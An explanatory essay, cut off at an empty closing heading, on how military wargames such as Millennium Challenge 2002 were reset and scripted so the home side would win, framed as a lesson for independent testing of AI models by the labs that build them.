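# Military wargames whose rules were changed so that the home side would win, and what they teach about independent testing at AI labs

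## How a wargame works and when a reset is legitimate

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people on opposing sides make decisions, and rules or umpires determine the results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Wargaming Handbook* (2017) traces the modern form to Prussia in the 1820s, when an officer named von Reiswitz and his son wrote instructions for simulating battlefield manoeuvres. The chief of the general staff introduced the game to the army, and other countries copied it. Armed forces now use wargames to teach officers, to think through unfamiliar problems and to find out whether a plan would work against an enemy trying to defeat it.

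That last use works only if the plan can lose. In several documented cases it could not lose, or could not lose for long, because the organisers brought back sunk ships, took away the enemy's best weapon or settled the ending beforehand. The most famous case is the US exercise Millennium Challenge 2002. AI companies have a related problem, since they often set the terms on which anyone tests their models for dangerous faults. But military organisers also restore losses and restrain the enemy for good reasons, so a charge of rigging is hard to judge without knowing what the game was for.

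### Who takes part

The home side is the team that represents the organisation running the game, and the game tests that team's plan, idea or product. People sometimes call it the defending side, meaning that it defends the plan, though it may be the invader on the map. The opposing force is the team that plays the enemy. In US and NATO exercises, the home side is Blue and the opposing force is Red. The Chinese military reverses these colours. NATO Allied Command Transformation's *NATO Wargaming Handbook* advises dropping colours and naming each team after the country or organisation it represents.

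A red team is any group whose job is to attack a plan, system or belief to find its weaknesses, whether or not it plays in a wargame. The UK Ministry of Defence warns readers not to confuse it with the "red cell", the players who act as the enemy.

The control group, or white cell, consists of the organisers and umpires who run the game. They work for a sponsor, the senior officer or official who asked for the game and will use its results. The opposing force often works for the control group. NATO Allied Command Transformation lists the opposing force under "non-player teams" because in many games it acts partly or wholly under the game director's orders and helps the game meet its objectives. Its independence therefore varies from game to game.

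An exercise is a practice operation, often with real troops and equipment, and it may contain a wargame. In *War Gamers' Handbook*, a guide for staff at the US Naval War College, Burns points out that wargame players are free of the safety rules, territorial boundaries and training objectives that bind real forces.

### One move, from order to result

In an invented game, Blue, the home side, plans to land a brigade on an island that Red holds. The brigade travels in four transport ships, and the landing needs at least three of them. The ships must first pass through a strait, where Red has hidden twenty anti-ship missiles on lorries along the shore. The game is scheduled to last three days. Blue is due to pass through the strait on the first day, land on the second, and move fuel and ammunition inland on the third.

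In a closed wargame, the two teams sit in separate rooms and only the umpires see everything. Mouat (2025), who heads the British military's wargaming school, shows the standard layout, in which players send orders to an umpire with a master map and get reports back. In an open game, every player sees all the forces.

Blue's commander orders the transports through the strait at night, with escorts ahead. Red's commander tells the lorry crews to wait until the transports reach the narrowest part and then fire five missiles at each. Each team records its action, its reasons and the outcome it wants on what Burns calls a move sheet. The umpires plot the two orders on the master map, decide that Blue's escorts have not spotted the lorries, and then consider the missiles.

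The umpires then adjudicate, which means they decide what the action achieved. Suppose the rules give each missile a one-in-five chance of hitting, and one hit puts a transport out of action. A deterministic rule applies the average. Five missiles fired at each ship average one hit, so Blue loses all four transports every time. The glossary *Wargame Related Acronyms and Terms* defines the alternative, stochastic adjudication, as a method that tries to reproduce the range of plausible real-world outcomes. This usually involves dice or a computer's random numbers. Some ships then take two hits and others none, and Blue loses an average of 2.7 of the four. The umpires roll twenty times, once for each missile, and three transports are out of action.

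Both methods are rigid, meaning that the rules decide the result. In free adjudication, the umpires rely on their professional judgement. Burns says the Naval War College often uses this method because large-scale games depend more on experts than on tables. Semi-rigid adjudication combines the two approaches, so the rules produce a result and the umpires may overrule it. They might decide, for instance, that three ships is too harsh a result and reduce it to one. The UK Ministry of Defence calls this moderation and accepts it as a way to steer a training game or trim an extreme result. It also recognises that steadily pulling results towards the average can hide how badly a plan would cope with bad luck.

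Here the umpires let the three losses stand. They tell Blue that three transports are burning and that nobody knows where the missiles came from. They tell Red what its lookouts could have seen, and the next move begins from there. Wargames have used this cycle since at least 1905. Halstead's *Plans, Pedagogy, and Paper Wars* reconstructs from the archives a British Army wargame of that year about a German advance through Belgium. Each of its nine turns consisted of an intelligence report, new orders from the players and a ruling by the umpires.

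Up to this point the game has been free play, meaning that both commanders have chosen their own actions and either could have lost. Scripting means that someone fixes events or results, in advance or during the game, regardless of what the players do. Many games combine the two. Burns describes one-sided games, in which a single team faces prewritten events; "1½-sided" games, in which the control group improvises the enemy's moves to force particular decisions; and two-sided games, whose rules run from restrictive to entirely free. A reset restores lost forces, or returns the game to an earlier position, so that play can continue. It can happen in any of these games, including one that has been entirely free until then.

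### Training, exploring and testing

Whether that matters depends on the game's purpose. A training game is useful for what the players learn by making decisions and living with the results. An exploratory game is for a problem that nobody understands well yet. The players try things, and the analysts look for patterns afterwards. Burns calls such games inductive. A test starts from a claim, such as "this plan gets the brigade ashore", and the organisers watch for play that supports or refutes it.

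Real games seldom serve only training or only analysis. Halstead argues that a game can both teach its players and yield new knowledge, even when its organisers present it as doing only one of these. But the UK Ministry of Defence repeats the 1966 advice of Francis McHugh, a wargamer at the US Naval War College, that organisers do better to choose one primary objective. The designer of a training game starts by asking who needs training and what should happen to them, while the designer of an analytical game starts by asking what the question is and what data would answer it.

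Testing is also what wargames do least well. NATO Allied Command Transformation cautions that wargames "are not validation tools by themselves", though they can form part of a validation process. Players choose differently each time, so nobody can repeat a game exactly, and a single run shows that something could happen but not how likely it is. A loss still reveals a way the plan can fail, but a win shows only that this particular enemy, on this occasion and with these dice, did not stop it. Most of what a test can teach therefore comes from the home side's defeats, which a reset can remove.

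### Why organisers restore ships and restrain the enemy

The plainest reason to reset a wargame is limited time. General Kernan, whose command ran Millennium Challenge 2002, made this case to reporters a month after it ended, in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). In a real crisis, Kernan said, a commander takes as long as the job requires. An exercise has a closing date, a fixed number of troops and a list of things the organisers must get done, so "sometimes you interfere a little bit". Kernan was defending his own event against criticism, which is a reason to treat his account of it with caution, but his general point is hard to dispute. If Blue's fleet sinks on the first morning, the people who came to practise unloading ships on the third day have nothing to do, and assembling them again may take a long time.

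Live forces make this worse. Organisers can put a symbol back on a computer map in seconds, as Kernan noted, but they cannot so easily send a real battalion back to its starting point, and the ships and aircraft may be due elsewhere the following week. Safety also limits what the enemy can do, since no umpire will let a real speedboat ram a real destroyer.

Organisers may also restrict the opposing force to keep the game on its subject. If the sponsor wants to study how a headquarters copes with a cyberattack, it won't find out from a game in which the opposing force ignores computers and wins with artillery. NATO Allied Command Transformation also mentions games about an adversary's decisions in which the organisers constrain the friendly side.

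A reset made for a bad reason looks the same on the map as a legitimate one, so an observer who sees only that sunken ships are back in play cannot tell why they were restored. NATO Allied Command Transformation describes games whose design almost guarantees the outcome the sponsor wants, such as those with a weak adversary team that makes the friendly team look good. It also complains about senior leaders who undo months of preparation by acting on a new idea in the middle of play.

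### Three questions for judging an intervention

The score also can't settle whether a reset was legitimate. In slides on adjudication, Mouat (2025) warns players against deciding that a game was good because they won or bad because they lost. Three other questions are more useful, and each draws on the handbooks' existing guidance for organisers.

An intervention that directly follows a home-side defeat needs a better explanation if it was not planned in advance. NATO Allied Command Transformation wants the sponsor and the game team to agree on constraints, limitations and assumptions at their first planning meetings. If they write down beforehand that the landing will go ahead whatever happens in the strait, nobody can later say that they invented the rule because Blue was losing. Advance agreement is not enough to make a rule fair, since organisers can cripple an enemy as easily during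 planning as during the game. Some improvised decisions are also justified, such as when computers crash or storms ground real aircraft.

*Was the first result kept on record?* The UK Ministry of Defence asks for an audit trail, a written account of every decision and the reason for it. Without that record, a second run replaces the first instead of adding to the evidence. The ministry's handbook includes an example from business. FMC Corporation, which made the Bradley armoured vehicle, ran a wargame about a merger with a division of General Dynamics, and the game pointed to a different partner. The head of the company disliked this and had the game replayed several times on different assumptions. The answer stayed the same, and he eventually accepted it. The replays strengthened the finding because the earlier results still counted.

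The mistake organisers most easily make in good faith is to claim more than the altered game can support. The scenario of the 1905 British game assumed that Germany would enter Belgium only after months of war with France, and with a fairly small force. Halstead recounts how these assumptions turned into a belief that Britain would have time to spare, which took years to dislodge. More than a century later, the UK Ministry of Defence credited the same game with predicting the Schlieffen plan, Germany's design for a sweep through Belgium. Halstead objects that the march through Belgium was a condition of the scenario and not something a player discovered.

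In the strait, three of Blue's four transports are out of action, so the landing is impossible. The control group puts the three ships back on the map, forbids Red any further missile attacks and continues the game. The brigade lands on the second day, and supplies are moving inland by the third evening.

Suppose the purpose of the game was to train sixty supply officers. The organisers wrote in the plan that the landing would take place regardless, recorded the losses in the strait in the log, and wrote in the final report that the officers practised unloading a brigade and were slow with the fuel. The reset did no harm, and without it the officers would have learned nothing about unloading.

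Suppose instead that the purpose was to find out whether Blue's plan works, and the final report says that the brigade got ashore. Every event in the report happened, but the conclusion that the plan works is still wrong. Under the original rules, the chance that at least three transports survive five missiles each is about 11 per cent. The control group cannot blame bad luck, because three losses is close to the average. Even if a landing would succeed nine times in ten once the ships were through, the whole plan would succeed only about one time in ten (0.11 × 0.9). Blue's actions on the second and third days are relevant only to the nine-in-ten figure. The reset discarded the first morning's result, which was the evidence about whether the ships could get through the strait.

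A control group that wanted to keep the test valid could have stopped and reported the loss. It could have replayed the strait with fresh dice and published both results, or let Blue change the plan, perhaps by hunting for the lorries first, and try again against a Red team that was free to respond. It could even have made the same reset and reported separately that the fleet did not get through and that a fleet that did get through could unload in two days. Sponsors who want both training and a test result from the same expensive event need these separate findings, because a reset that lets the training continue also overrides the result of the test.

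## Millennium Challenge 2002: the attack, the reset and the scripted ending

The US military intended Millennium Challenge 2002 to be both a training event and a test. The exercise opened on 24 July 2002. On the fourth day, the opposing force destroyed much of the home side's fleet while real paratroopers and marines were waiting to carry out an invasion that depended on it. The control group restored most of the ships. Two days later it began directing the opposing force, and the exercise ended on 15 August with a victory for the home side.

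Paul Van Riper, the retired Marine lieutenant general who commanded the opposing force, dated his account 12 August 2002, before the exercise was over. The Pentagon kept the report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), secret for more than twenty years. A staff member at the National Security Archive, a group that presses for the release of government records, requested it in 2013, and five agencies reviewed it before the Pentagon released part of it (National Security Archive, 2024). The Archive's copy is now publicly available.

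Van Riper's report is usually the better source where accounts disagree, because the others rely more on what people remembered years later. He was hardly neutral, since he distrusted the ideas under test and was furious at how the organisers treated him. But he copied the control group's messages into the report and rated each restriction by how much it would distort the results, sometimes conceding that the distortion was minor.

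### An experiment ordered by Congress

Congress ordered the exercise to explore the problems that US commanders would face after 2010, and it told the military to use live troops as well as computer simulation. Requiring both caused much of the later trouble. US Joint Forces Command, Kernan's headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, was given the job and spent two years and $250 million on it. Zenko (2015), who interviewed most of the senior officials involved, reports in *Millennium Challenge* that 13,500 service members took part at nine live training sites and seventeen simulation sites. Kernan said in *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* that his staff had linked 42 computer programs belonging to different services to run the simulated battle.

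The scenario was set in 2007. Blue, the home side, had 350 players under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. His headquarters had less than two weeks to get ready, because it replaced one that had prepared for the role for eighteen months but left for Afghanistan in June. Van Riper had ninety people playing Red, a Gulf country that most participants took to be Iraq or Iran. He played the general in charge of southern Red, and Robert Oakley, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, played the country's supreme leader.

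The exercise tested an idea called rapid decisive operations, in which Blue was supposed to know its enemy so well, and strike at such well-chosen points, that the war would end quickly and with little destruction. Two other ideas were meant to make this possible. Operational net assessment meant studying the enemy as connected political, economic and military systems, so that planners could see which links mattered most. In effects-based operations, commanders decide what effect they want on the enemy, then choose among diplomacy, information, economic pressure and force to produce it. According to the summary of the command's final report, hosted by the Hoover Institution, the purpose was to assess whether a US task force could fight this way within the decade.

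That sounds like a test, and Kernan called it one. He told reporters that an experiment, unlike an ordinary exercise, tries out a hypothesis. The planning papers were less clear. Van Riper read them to find out how the command would judge the concepts and found that the verb changed from paper to paper: demonstrate, assess, explore, develop, support. In its analysis plan, the command defined a successful experiment as one that led to "validation, refinement, modification, and/or revision" of rapid decisive operations. *Largest Military Experiment to Test Transformation Theories* (Garamone, 2002), published by the Pentagon's news service, reported that Kernan said before the start that he expected some things to fail. But the command's definition did not include rejecting the concept, so under that definition even a thorough defeat could only lead to a new version of it.

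### Unified Vision 2001 and the promise of free play

Van Riper had reason to want guarantees. He had played the enemy in the command's previous large exercise, Unified Vision 2001, as the leader of a landlocked regional power with 21 ballistic missiles buried deep underground. At a crucial point the control group told him that Blue had destroyed all 21, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The organisers ruled this way because they assumed that future US radars and sensors would find such targets.

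The command then reported to Congress that the exercise had corroborated effects-based operations. This was circular, since the organisers had put the sensors' success into the game. Van Riper complained that the claim was untrue and, Zenko writes, received a promise that "next year will be a free play and honest exercise". Kernan had made much the same promise in public shortly before Millennium Challenge began, saying the opposing force had "the ability to win here".

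### Unequal terms before the first shot

The two sides' forces were far from equal, though free play does not require them to be. Red could have only what a country like it might plausibly own in 2007, and Van Riper's staff had to supply detailed evidence for every weapon they wanted. Blue's forces included two planned land-attack destroyers, an airborne laser, new ballistic missile interceptors, and an underwater listening system for which the Navy had not yet approved a formal requirement. Zenko notes that the Pentagon did not expect to field some of this equipment, including the laser, until well after 2007.

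An exercise about a future force has to give that force its future weapons, but this one equipped the two sides using different assumptions about the future, and it gave Blue more missile interceptors than could have been built in time. The first fifty of a new ship-launched interceptor were due in 2008. By Van Riper's count, Blue fired 117 missiles of the kinds meant to stop ballistic missiles, 67 more than would have existed even if the first fifty had arrived a year early. He wanted nobody to draw any conclusion from Blue's success in missile defence. He was more cautious about the rest of the equipment, and wrote that the simulation was too coarse to show what difference it had made.

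Red also had to let Blue's forces reach the Gulf. In the scenario, they sailed there during the seventeen days between the last preparatory session and the start of play. Van Riper had planned to use those days to lay mines and have terrorists fire missiles at US ships from merchant vessels. The control group refused to allow this, saying that Blue would have no chance to adjust its plans during that time. When play began, a carrier group, an amphibious group, minesweepers and the first army and air force units were already in the Gulf.

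The control group kept refusing attacks after the exercise began. On 27 July Van Riper's team wanted terrorists to shoot down one of the civilian airliners that the military charters in wartime. The control group refused because real operations had left the computer processing Blue's deployment short of memory, and nobody could stop or alter the run. It also rejected the team's plan to attack a tanker aircraft the next day. It later allowed some attacks on the deployment, but by Van Riper's account only once their effect on Blue was manageable.

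The computer problem may well have been real, but it still removed part of the test. Kernan had told reporters that the exercise would examine whether US forces could assure their access to a battlefield, and Blue never had to fight its way into the Gulf. Van Riper rated the damage these decisions did to the experiment as moderate, or moderate to significant for the aircraft decision.

Red also could not begin any significant attack between nine in the evening and nine in the morning, when it could only respond to what Blue did. The control group explained that it had too few people to run the simulation around the clock. On 28 July it changed the rule to let Red's troops change position on land but forbid its ships to move at all. At 3.40 the next morning it changed the rule again. Both fleets could now move, though Red's ships could not stalk Blue's, and on land "Red forces will not initiate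 combat but Blue may".

Zenko writes that the night rule barred both sides from attacking, but the message of 29 July shows that by then this was no longer true on land. Van Riper thought the repeated changes did little harm beyond distracting his staff for two days. He thought the original restriction was a serious problem, however, and advised against using any result from the night hours.

Several simulation programs were tied to real military systems, so Red could fire its ballistic missiles only within set periods and had to give notice in advance, which took away much of its ability to surprise Blue. Van Riper had also meant to keep Blue guessing whether his general was a rogue or was acting on the supreme leader's orders. The control group prevented this for the first two days because the civilian officials who would have had to work on the question for Blue were busy with their real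 jobs.

### How Red prepared the strike

On 23 July, before play had officially begun, Red received a formal warning from Blue that threatened military action over a group of disputed islands. Two days later, Blue issued a declaration with eight demands and gave Red until 10 a.m. US Eastern time on 27 July to meet them. According to Zenko, the last demand was surrender. Van Riper expected Blue to attack at the deadline.

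Van Riper decided to strike first after he tried twice to open talks and Blue did not respond. He accepted that the organisers could not let negotiations succeed, but he was puzzled that Blue did not even pretend to negotiate in order to hide its intentions. The organisers needed a war to keep to their timetable, and a reasonably alert enemy could see it coming. Outside the exercise, the Bush administration had just announced a policy of attacking threats before they matured.

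Red next had to give orders without Blue hearing them. Blue's advantage lay in intercepting electronic signals, so Red avoided sending important ones. Couriers carried the most sensitive messages. Airfield control towers used flashing lights instead of the usual radio calls before take-off. Van Riper discouraged using mobile and satellite phones except for routine messages, which were sent in code. He relied on commanders who had known one another for years and could act on general instructions. Most of the war was simulated on computers, so in practice he went in person to see the players who ran his air, land and sea forces.

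Later versions of the story are more colourful. An August 2002 *New York Times* article, summarised by Dawn, reported that the couriers rode motorcycles and that code words in the morning call to prayer launched the attack. Jones's *How the U.S. military lost a $250 million war game in minutes* describes the tower lights as lanterns. Van Riper's report supports the use of couriers and lights.

These methods worked in the game only if the umpires accepted them. A team in the control group used a computer model to work out how Blue's bombing would affect Red's communications. The team assumed that once Blue had destroyed certain links, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could intercept, as an American headquarters might have done. It dropped the assumption only after detailed briefings from Van Riper's people. The umpires had introduced this bias without any senior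 officer intervening, by imagining an enemy who behaved as they would.

On 26 July Red openly rehearsed the strike with about two-thirds of the aircraft assigned to it, keeping them over land, and Blue did not react. An intelligence assessment on Blue's side, dated 15 July, had described Red's flights over water as training to make missiles from the surface and the air reach a valuable US ship at nearly the same moment, which was what Red planned to do. Van Riper asked in his report why an assessment system designed to understand the enemy had failed to draw any conclusion from this.

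### The attack of 27 July

Early on 27 July a second group of Blue amphibious ships passed through the strait into the Gulf, and Red attacked that day. It fired missiles from land, from commercial ships and from aircraft flying low with their radios off, while boats loaded with explosives made suicide attacks. Aegis, the radar and missile system protecting Blue's carrier group, could track and shoot at only a limited number of missiles at once, and Red fired more than it could handle. Van Riper told Zenko that the attack was over in "five, maybe ten minutes".

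Many people remember the speedboats, but they were probably the least important part of the attack. Van Riper's report groups small boats with fishing vessels, pirates, miniature submarines and captured freighters, and he wrote that all of them "had minimal effects". He was describing the whole exercise, but he would hardly have written that if small boats had sunk a carrier. The report's ship-by-ship assessment deals with how many missiles hit and how heavy their warheads were.

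Van Riper remembered that nobody in the exercise headquarters seemed to know what to do. Gary Luck, the retired general who led the control group, phoned Kernan to say that Van Riper had "slimed" all the ships. Bell later admitted losing his navy and called the loss a disaster that taught everyone a great lesson.

### How many ships?

Zenko says the attack sank nineteen ships, including the carrier, several cruisers and five amphibious ships, and most people now repeat that figure. Jones also gives nineteen. Neither explains whether the number came from the computers, an umpire or someone's later reconstruction. When the *New York Times* asked at the time how badly the attack had damaged the fleet, officers declined to say, because much of the exercise was still classified.

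Van Riper's report contains two other assessments. The first came from a retired naval officer with thirty years' experience in surface ships, who had commanded a group that trains sailors to fight fires and control damage. The officer reviewed the missile hits ship by ship and marked some vessels as destroyed and others as out of action. The losses included several major warships and four amphibious ships, one fewer than Zenko's five. "Sunk" may not describe all of these losses, since a ship that is out of action can still be afloat.

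The expert then corrected for a flaw that had helped Red. The linked simulation programs did not work together properly, and Blue's defensive missiles had been unable to shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. The expert removed every hit by an air-launched missile, which was generous to Blue, since working defences would have missed some of those missiles. This restored only one ship, the cruiser *Antietam*, because missiles fired from land and from ships had done nearly all the damage on their own.

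The control group made the other assessment, which was the one that counted. It ruled that Red had destroyed four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. It listed as fully operational some vessels that the expert had listed as destroyed or out of action. It listed another as damaged and limited to fifteen knots.

Van Riper wrote that the control group had worked backwards to its figure for Blue's losses, from the "minimal ships needed to enable Blue JTF to continue the exercise" (JTF stands for joint task force, Blue's combined command). The organisers first decided how many ships the invasion required and then declared that those ships had survived. An umpire can reasonably disagree with an expert about what a missile does to a cruiser, but the control group had not based its figure on missile damage. Jones mentions a different justification, an umpire's ruling that the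 attack would not have happened in a real war. If that had been the actual reason, the control group would not have needed to count four losses or match the count to the requirements of the landing.

Kernan's explanation to Zenko fits Van Riper's. Troops of the 82nd Airborne Division were waiting at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, ships were off San Diego, and more forces were at Fort Irwin, the army's training centre in the Californian desert. The services had lent them for a forcible entry, an invasion against resistance, and the live part had to take place within a 36-hour window. "I didn't have a lot of choice," Kernan said, and he told the control group to refloat the sunken ships.

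Van Riper wrote that the gap between what the simulation produced and what the control group announced continued to the end and affected air and land forces too, although people usually describe the episode as a single reset, after which play resumed. Bell's team learned from the first attack and, in Zenko's account, fended off the ones that followed. Because the umpires were still correcting the computers' results, it is hard to say how much of that improvement was Blue's own.

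### Orders that bypassed Van Riper

By 29 July the landing was close, but Red's air defences still covered the routes that the transport aircraft would fly. The organisers said Blue had "not set conditions" for the invasion, meaning that it had not yet destroyed what stood in the way. The exercise director began sending instructions for Red's forces to the officer who played Van Riper's chief of staff, bypassing Van Riper.

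Outside the game, that officer headed the command's forces and simulation branch, and StrategyPage (2002) reported that his real-life superior was the chief referee. Van Riper could give him orders as an enemy general during the exercise, but afterward the officer would report to the referee again.

Van Riper's report reproduces two of the messages sent to his side that day. At 4.10 p.m. the control group sent a list of Red's remaining air-defence and coastal missile units, noting which were dead and which were "illuminating". A missile battery illuminates when it switches on its radar, which it needs to aim but which also shows the enemy where it is. The message set out a two-phase plan. For thirteen hours Red's units would "illuminate and absorb expected BLUE strikes to set conditions". The control group would then spend two hours turning off any that survived.

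So Red's batteries were to reveal their positions and wait to be bombed, and any that survived would be removed from the simulation. That removal makes the arrangement hard to defend as a test, because the route would be clear by 05:00 GMT whatever Blue did. The coastal missiles were also switched on, though whoever wrote the list added in capitals that this might be overkill.

The second message, sent at 8.32 that evening, gave the reason. Its author had worked most of the day to set conditions so that Blue could proceed, because the troops were "up against a real world event". One surviving missile unit lay close to the paratroopers' route and would have to be turned off. The organisers were adjusting the number of defenders at the objectives and were ready to open a corridor for the marines. The author noted that the final decision was not for colonels or contractors, and that a brigadier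 general still had to confirm it. The people doing this work treated it as a scheduling problem, and nothing in these messages suggests that anyone thought it improper.

Other accounts of the same days differ in the details. According to StrategyPage, the umpires ordered Van Riper to move his air defences out of the landing area. In Zenko's version, they told Red to place its weapons in the open and forbade it to fire at the transport aircraft bringing in troops or during the live parachute drop. The messages show radars going on and then off. These versions could all be true, since there may have been several orders. In all of them, the control group removed the defences that Blue had failed to remove.

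Blue flew its transports on the night of 30 July. By then it had destroyed the last of Red's most dangerous anti-aircraft missiles, though it had apparently missed this in its own damage assessment. Lieutenant General William Hobbins, who headed the air component, afterwards told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*Expeditionary Test*) that stealth aircraft had been able to "kick down the door" of the enemy's air defences and let other forces follow. It is unclear how much of that success came before the afternoon when the control group told Red to keep its radars on.

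Van Riper complained to Kernan, who told him that he was playing out of character. Van Riper then instructed his team to follow the chief of staff's orders and, six days into the exercise, gave up command. He stayed for the remaining seventeen days as an adviser and kept notes, although some reports said he had withdrawn in protest. He wrote in his own report, which does not describe a resignation, that from 29 July the exercise director's guidance had replaced his, and that Blue no longer faced an enemy commander who could think and adapt.

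### Chemical weapons

Red's strongest remaining threat was nerve gas. On 29 July Van Riper announced that he would use sarin the next day if Blue's troops invaded the mainland. The exercise director refused to allow it, on the grounds that it did not match the personality the organisers had created for Van Riper's character. Van Riper replied in his report that the command's own specialists had written that personality, and that it plainly included a readiness to use chemical weapons against an invasion.

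On 1 August the chief of staff, by now acting as Red's commander, asked again. The request was refused, this time because of classification rather than personality. The exercise was classified secret, and Blue's response to a chemical attack would have involved more closely guarded information. Either reason might have been good enough alone, but they look more like justifications for a conclusion the organisers had already reached, because they were given one after the other for the same decision. On 3 August the control group told Red that Blue's senior mentor, Van Riper's counterpart, would decide where Red's chemical weapons were.

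Van Riper thought this ban was among the more damaging, because gas was the main way a weaker army could offset Blue's advantages. He also admitted that the weapons had been useful without being fired, since he had repeatedly used them as bait to draw Blue into fights on bad ground.

When Blue attacked the last chemical storage site on 5 August, Bell chose to bomb it from the air to spare his own troops. Bombing a store of nerve agent can release the agent, but the control group ruled that the bombs had been completely effective and that there were no casualties.

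### Two islands surrender and a general dies

By 5 August Blue had turned to the four disputed islands. Its planners found they could not assemble enough troops to outnumber the defenders on all four. The control group told Red to script the surrender of two, so that Blue would only have to plan and carry out an attack on the other two.

Van Riper offered three possible explanations for why Blue needed this help, not all of them favourable to him. The designers might have made Red too strong at the start. Operational net assessment might have failed to show Blue where to concentrate its forces. Or the simulation might have scored earlier battles wrongly and left Red with too many troops. In an honest test, the organisers would have tried to find out which explanation was right, because the second would have counted against operational net assessment, one of the main ideas being tested. Because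 two islands surrendered on instruction, they didn't have to.

The concept also received undeserved credit. Early in the exercise, Blue planned a special forces raid on a terrorist group and a fishing company linked to it. At a review on 1 August, Bell discussed the plan at length as a sign that operational net assessment worked. Van Riper found that the information behind the plan had not come from the net assessment database. A special operations cell inside the control group had passed it straight to Blue's staff, and the organisers later built a connection to the database. It is not clear whether Bell knew where the information had come from. The raid was sound practice for the planners, but it would have misled anyone who used it to judge the concept.

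The last target was the enemy commander, the character Van Riper had played. When it became obvious that Blue was hunting for him, Red began entering his location in the simulation on 1 August. Blue searched with all its surveillance equipment but could not find him. From 5 August the organisers scripted his whereabouts day by day and invented intelligence that brought Blue's targets together in one place. On 9 August, the date the organisers had planned, Blue's special forces killed him there.

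According to Zenko, Blue achieved most of its objectives. It destroyed Red's navy and air force, secured the shipping lanes, and captured or neutralised the chemical weapons. The regime survived but was weakened, and Van Riper said Red still held the southern mainland when the fighting stopped. By his count, Blue took 23 days, from 12 July to 3 August, to bring up its forces and begin its offensive, which he considered neither rapid nor decisive.

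Van Riper concluded that the result had been predetermined since at least 31 July, and that the command could honestly present the exercise only as training that might have helped develop some procedures. The command publicly denied having rigged anything, but its final report later conceded that it had scripted the ending. Van Riper gave six copies of his own report to the command's senior officers and, he told Zenko, never heard back. He had also e-mailed his concerns to several colleagues, and the e-mail reached the *Army Times*. On 16 August, the day after the exercise ended, the paper published a story that included Van Riper's accusation that the most elaborate wargame in US history had been rigged. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008) reprints the story.

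## Was Millennium Challenge 2002 rigged?

People may call Millennium Challenge 2002 rigged for any of three reasons: the control group restored a fleet that Red had destroyed, it scripted much of the later fighting, and officials then told the public that the exercise had validated the ideas under test. Kernan had a good answer to the complaint about the fleet and a partial answer to the one about scripting, but he contradicted his colleagues on whether the exercise had validated those ideas.

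### Kernan's defence

Kernan answered his critics on 17 September 2002, in the press briefing *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned*. He began by distinguishing exercises from experiments. In an exercise, troops use their existing equipment and doctrine, and commanders measure them against known standards. An experiment looks at how a force might fight some years later, and if the right situations never arise, the organisers have nothing to observe. As an example, which his critics could have used against him, Kernan said his staff had pushed Bell into a raid before Blue was ready. They wanted to see how quickly the headquarters could absorb new intelligence, make a decision and get orders to the troops, so it hardly mattered for that purpose whether the raid succeeded.

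Kernan also said that time was limited because real operations needed the same aircraft and ships. He had the C-17 transport aircraft for only 36 hours. Some members of the control group knew about these limits, but Kernan said Van Riper did not, because Van Riper had wanted only his own side's information. Kernan granted that from Van Riper's position "an awful lot of what he had to say was valid". He also complained that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", an advantage that no real enemy would have. That complaint is hard to reconcile with his claim that Van Riper did not know about the limits, though Van Riper could have guessed the timetable without knowing the reasons for it.

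Kernan said the shortage of time also led to the ban on nerve gas. If Red had contaminated the landing area, a real commander would have waited for the gas to clear or landed somewhere else. Kernan could not wait and had few other training areas. This is the most convincing reason anyone gave for the ban, but in the report the National Security Archive obtained, Van Riper mentions only two other reasons, his character's personality and the secrecy rules. Major General Dean Cash, who directed the command's experiments, returned to the personality argument later in the same briefing.

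Kernan's explanation of how Blue lost its fleet weakened Van Riper's case more. Part of the Navy's training area off southern California stood in for the strait. *Fleet Battle Experiment Juliet* (Gallup, Schacher and Jensen, 2003), an analysis of the Navy's share of the exercise, lists no carrier among the live forces there. The live amphibious ships had to keep to fixed lanes because merchant ships used the same waters. When the software moved the simulated fleet to match the live ships, it suddenly placed a fleet that would normally fight from beyond the horizon just off the enemy's shore. Kernan said his staff noticed only when the ships appeared there, "about the time he [Van Riper] attacked".

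The ships could not defend themselves properly either. The Navy's simulation program was suited to battles on the open ocean, but the sea and sky in this exercise were full of merchant ships and airliners. When the staff turned on the fleet's automatic defences, the simulated ships began firing at the civilian traffic, so the staff switched the defences off.

### What remains of Red's victory

Van Riper's supporters reject the fighting after 29 July because the control group had interfered with Red. By the same standard, they should also be wary of the result on 27 July, when Red attacked ships that were in the wrong place and could not shoot back as real ones would.

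It is hard to say how much of the damage the faults explain, because accounts of them differ. The naval expert's recount corrected only for missiles launched from aircraft, and that correction saved one cruiser. Kernan described a broader problem. When a reporter pointed out that cruise missiles had done most of the damage, he replied that the missing defences might be the reason but that he had not yet looked into it. If the ships' defences against missiles from land and sea were also off, the recount still overstates Red's success. The recount also did not account for the fleet being close to shore, which gave the ships less time to react.

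The Navy protested to Kernan that it never fights this way, but that excuse is only partly convincing. Gallup and colleagues summarise Blue's mission as assuring access through a strait, which a fleet can't do entirely from beyond the horizon. A reporter asked Cash whether the exercise was also supposed to test fighting in crowded coastal waters. Cash did not think so, but he asked why Blue's staff had failed to anticipate the danger. Other flaws probably helped Blue. Gallup and colleagues complain that the Navy's experiments did little to track how many missiles each ship had left or how long resupply would take, and that players fired Harpoon anti-ship missiles at motor whaleboats.

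None of this changes the fact that operational net assessment gave Blue's staff no warning of Red's strike. Cash, who could see both sides, watched Red prepare it while Blue's staff had no idea it was coming, although Bell himself had begun to suspect something. "Well, obviously, it failed," Cash said of the assessment, though he thought that old planning habits shared the blame. The failure came before Red fired its first missile, so faults in the ships' positions or defences cannot account for it. That makes it better evidence about the concepts than the number of ships lost.

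Popular accounts leave most of this out, and Zenko complains that they generally tell only Van Riper's side. His examples include a *New York Times* column in which Nicholas Kristof drew the lesson that "hubris kills", and Malcolm Gladwell's book *Blink*, which praises Van Riper's style of decision-making. Zenko adds that Van Riper had decided before the exercise that the new concepts were dangerous, and set out to win outright to show it. That is a good reason to check his claims, but a red team is supposed to want the plan to fail.

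### Restoring the fleet

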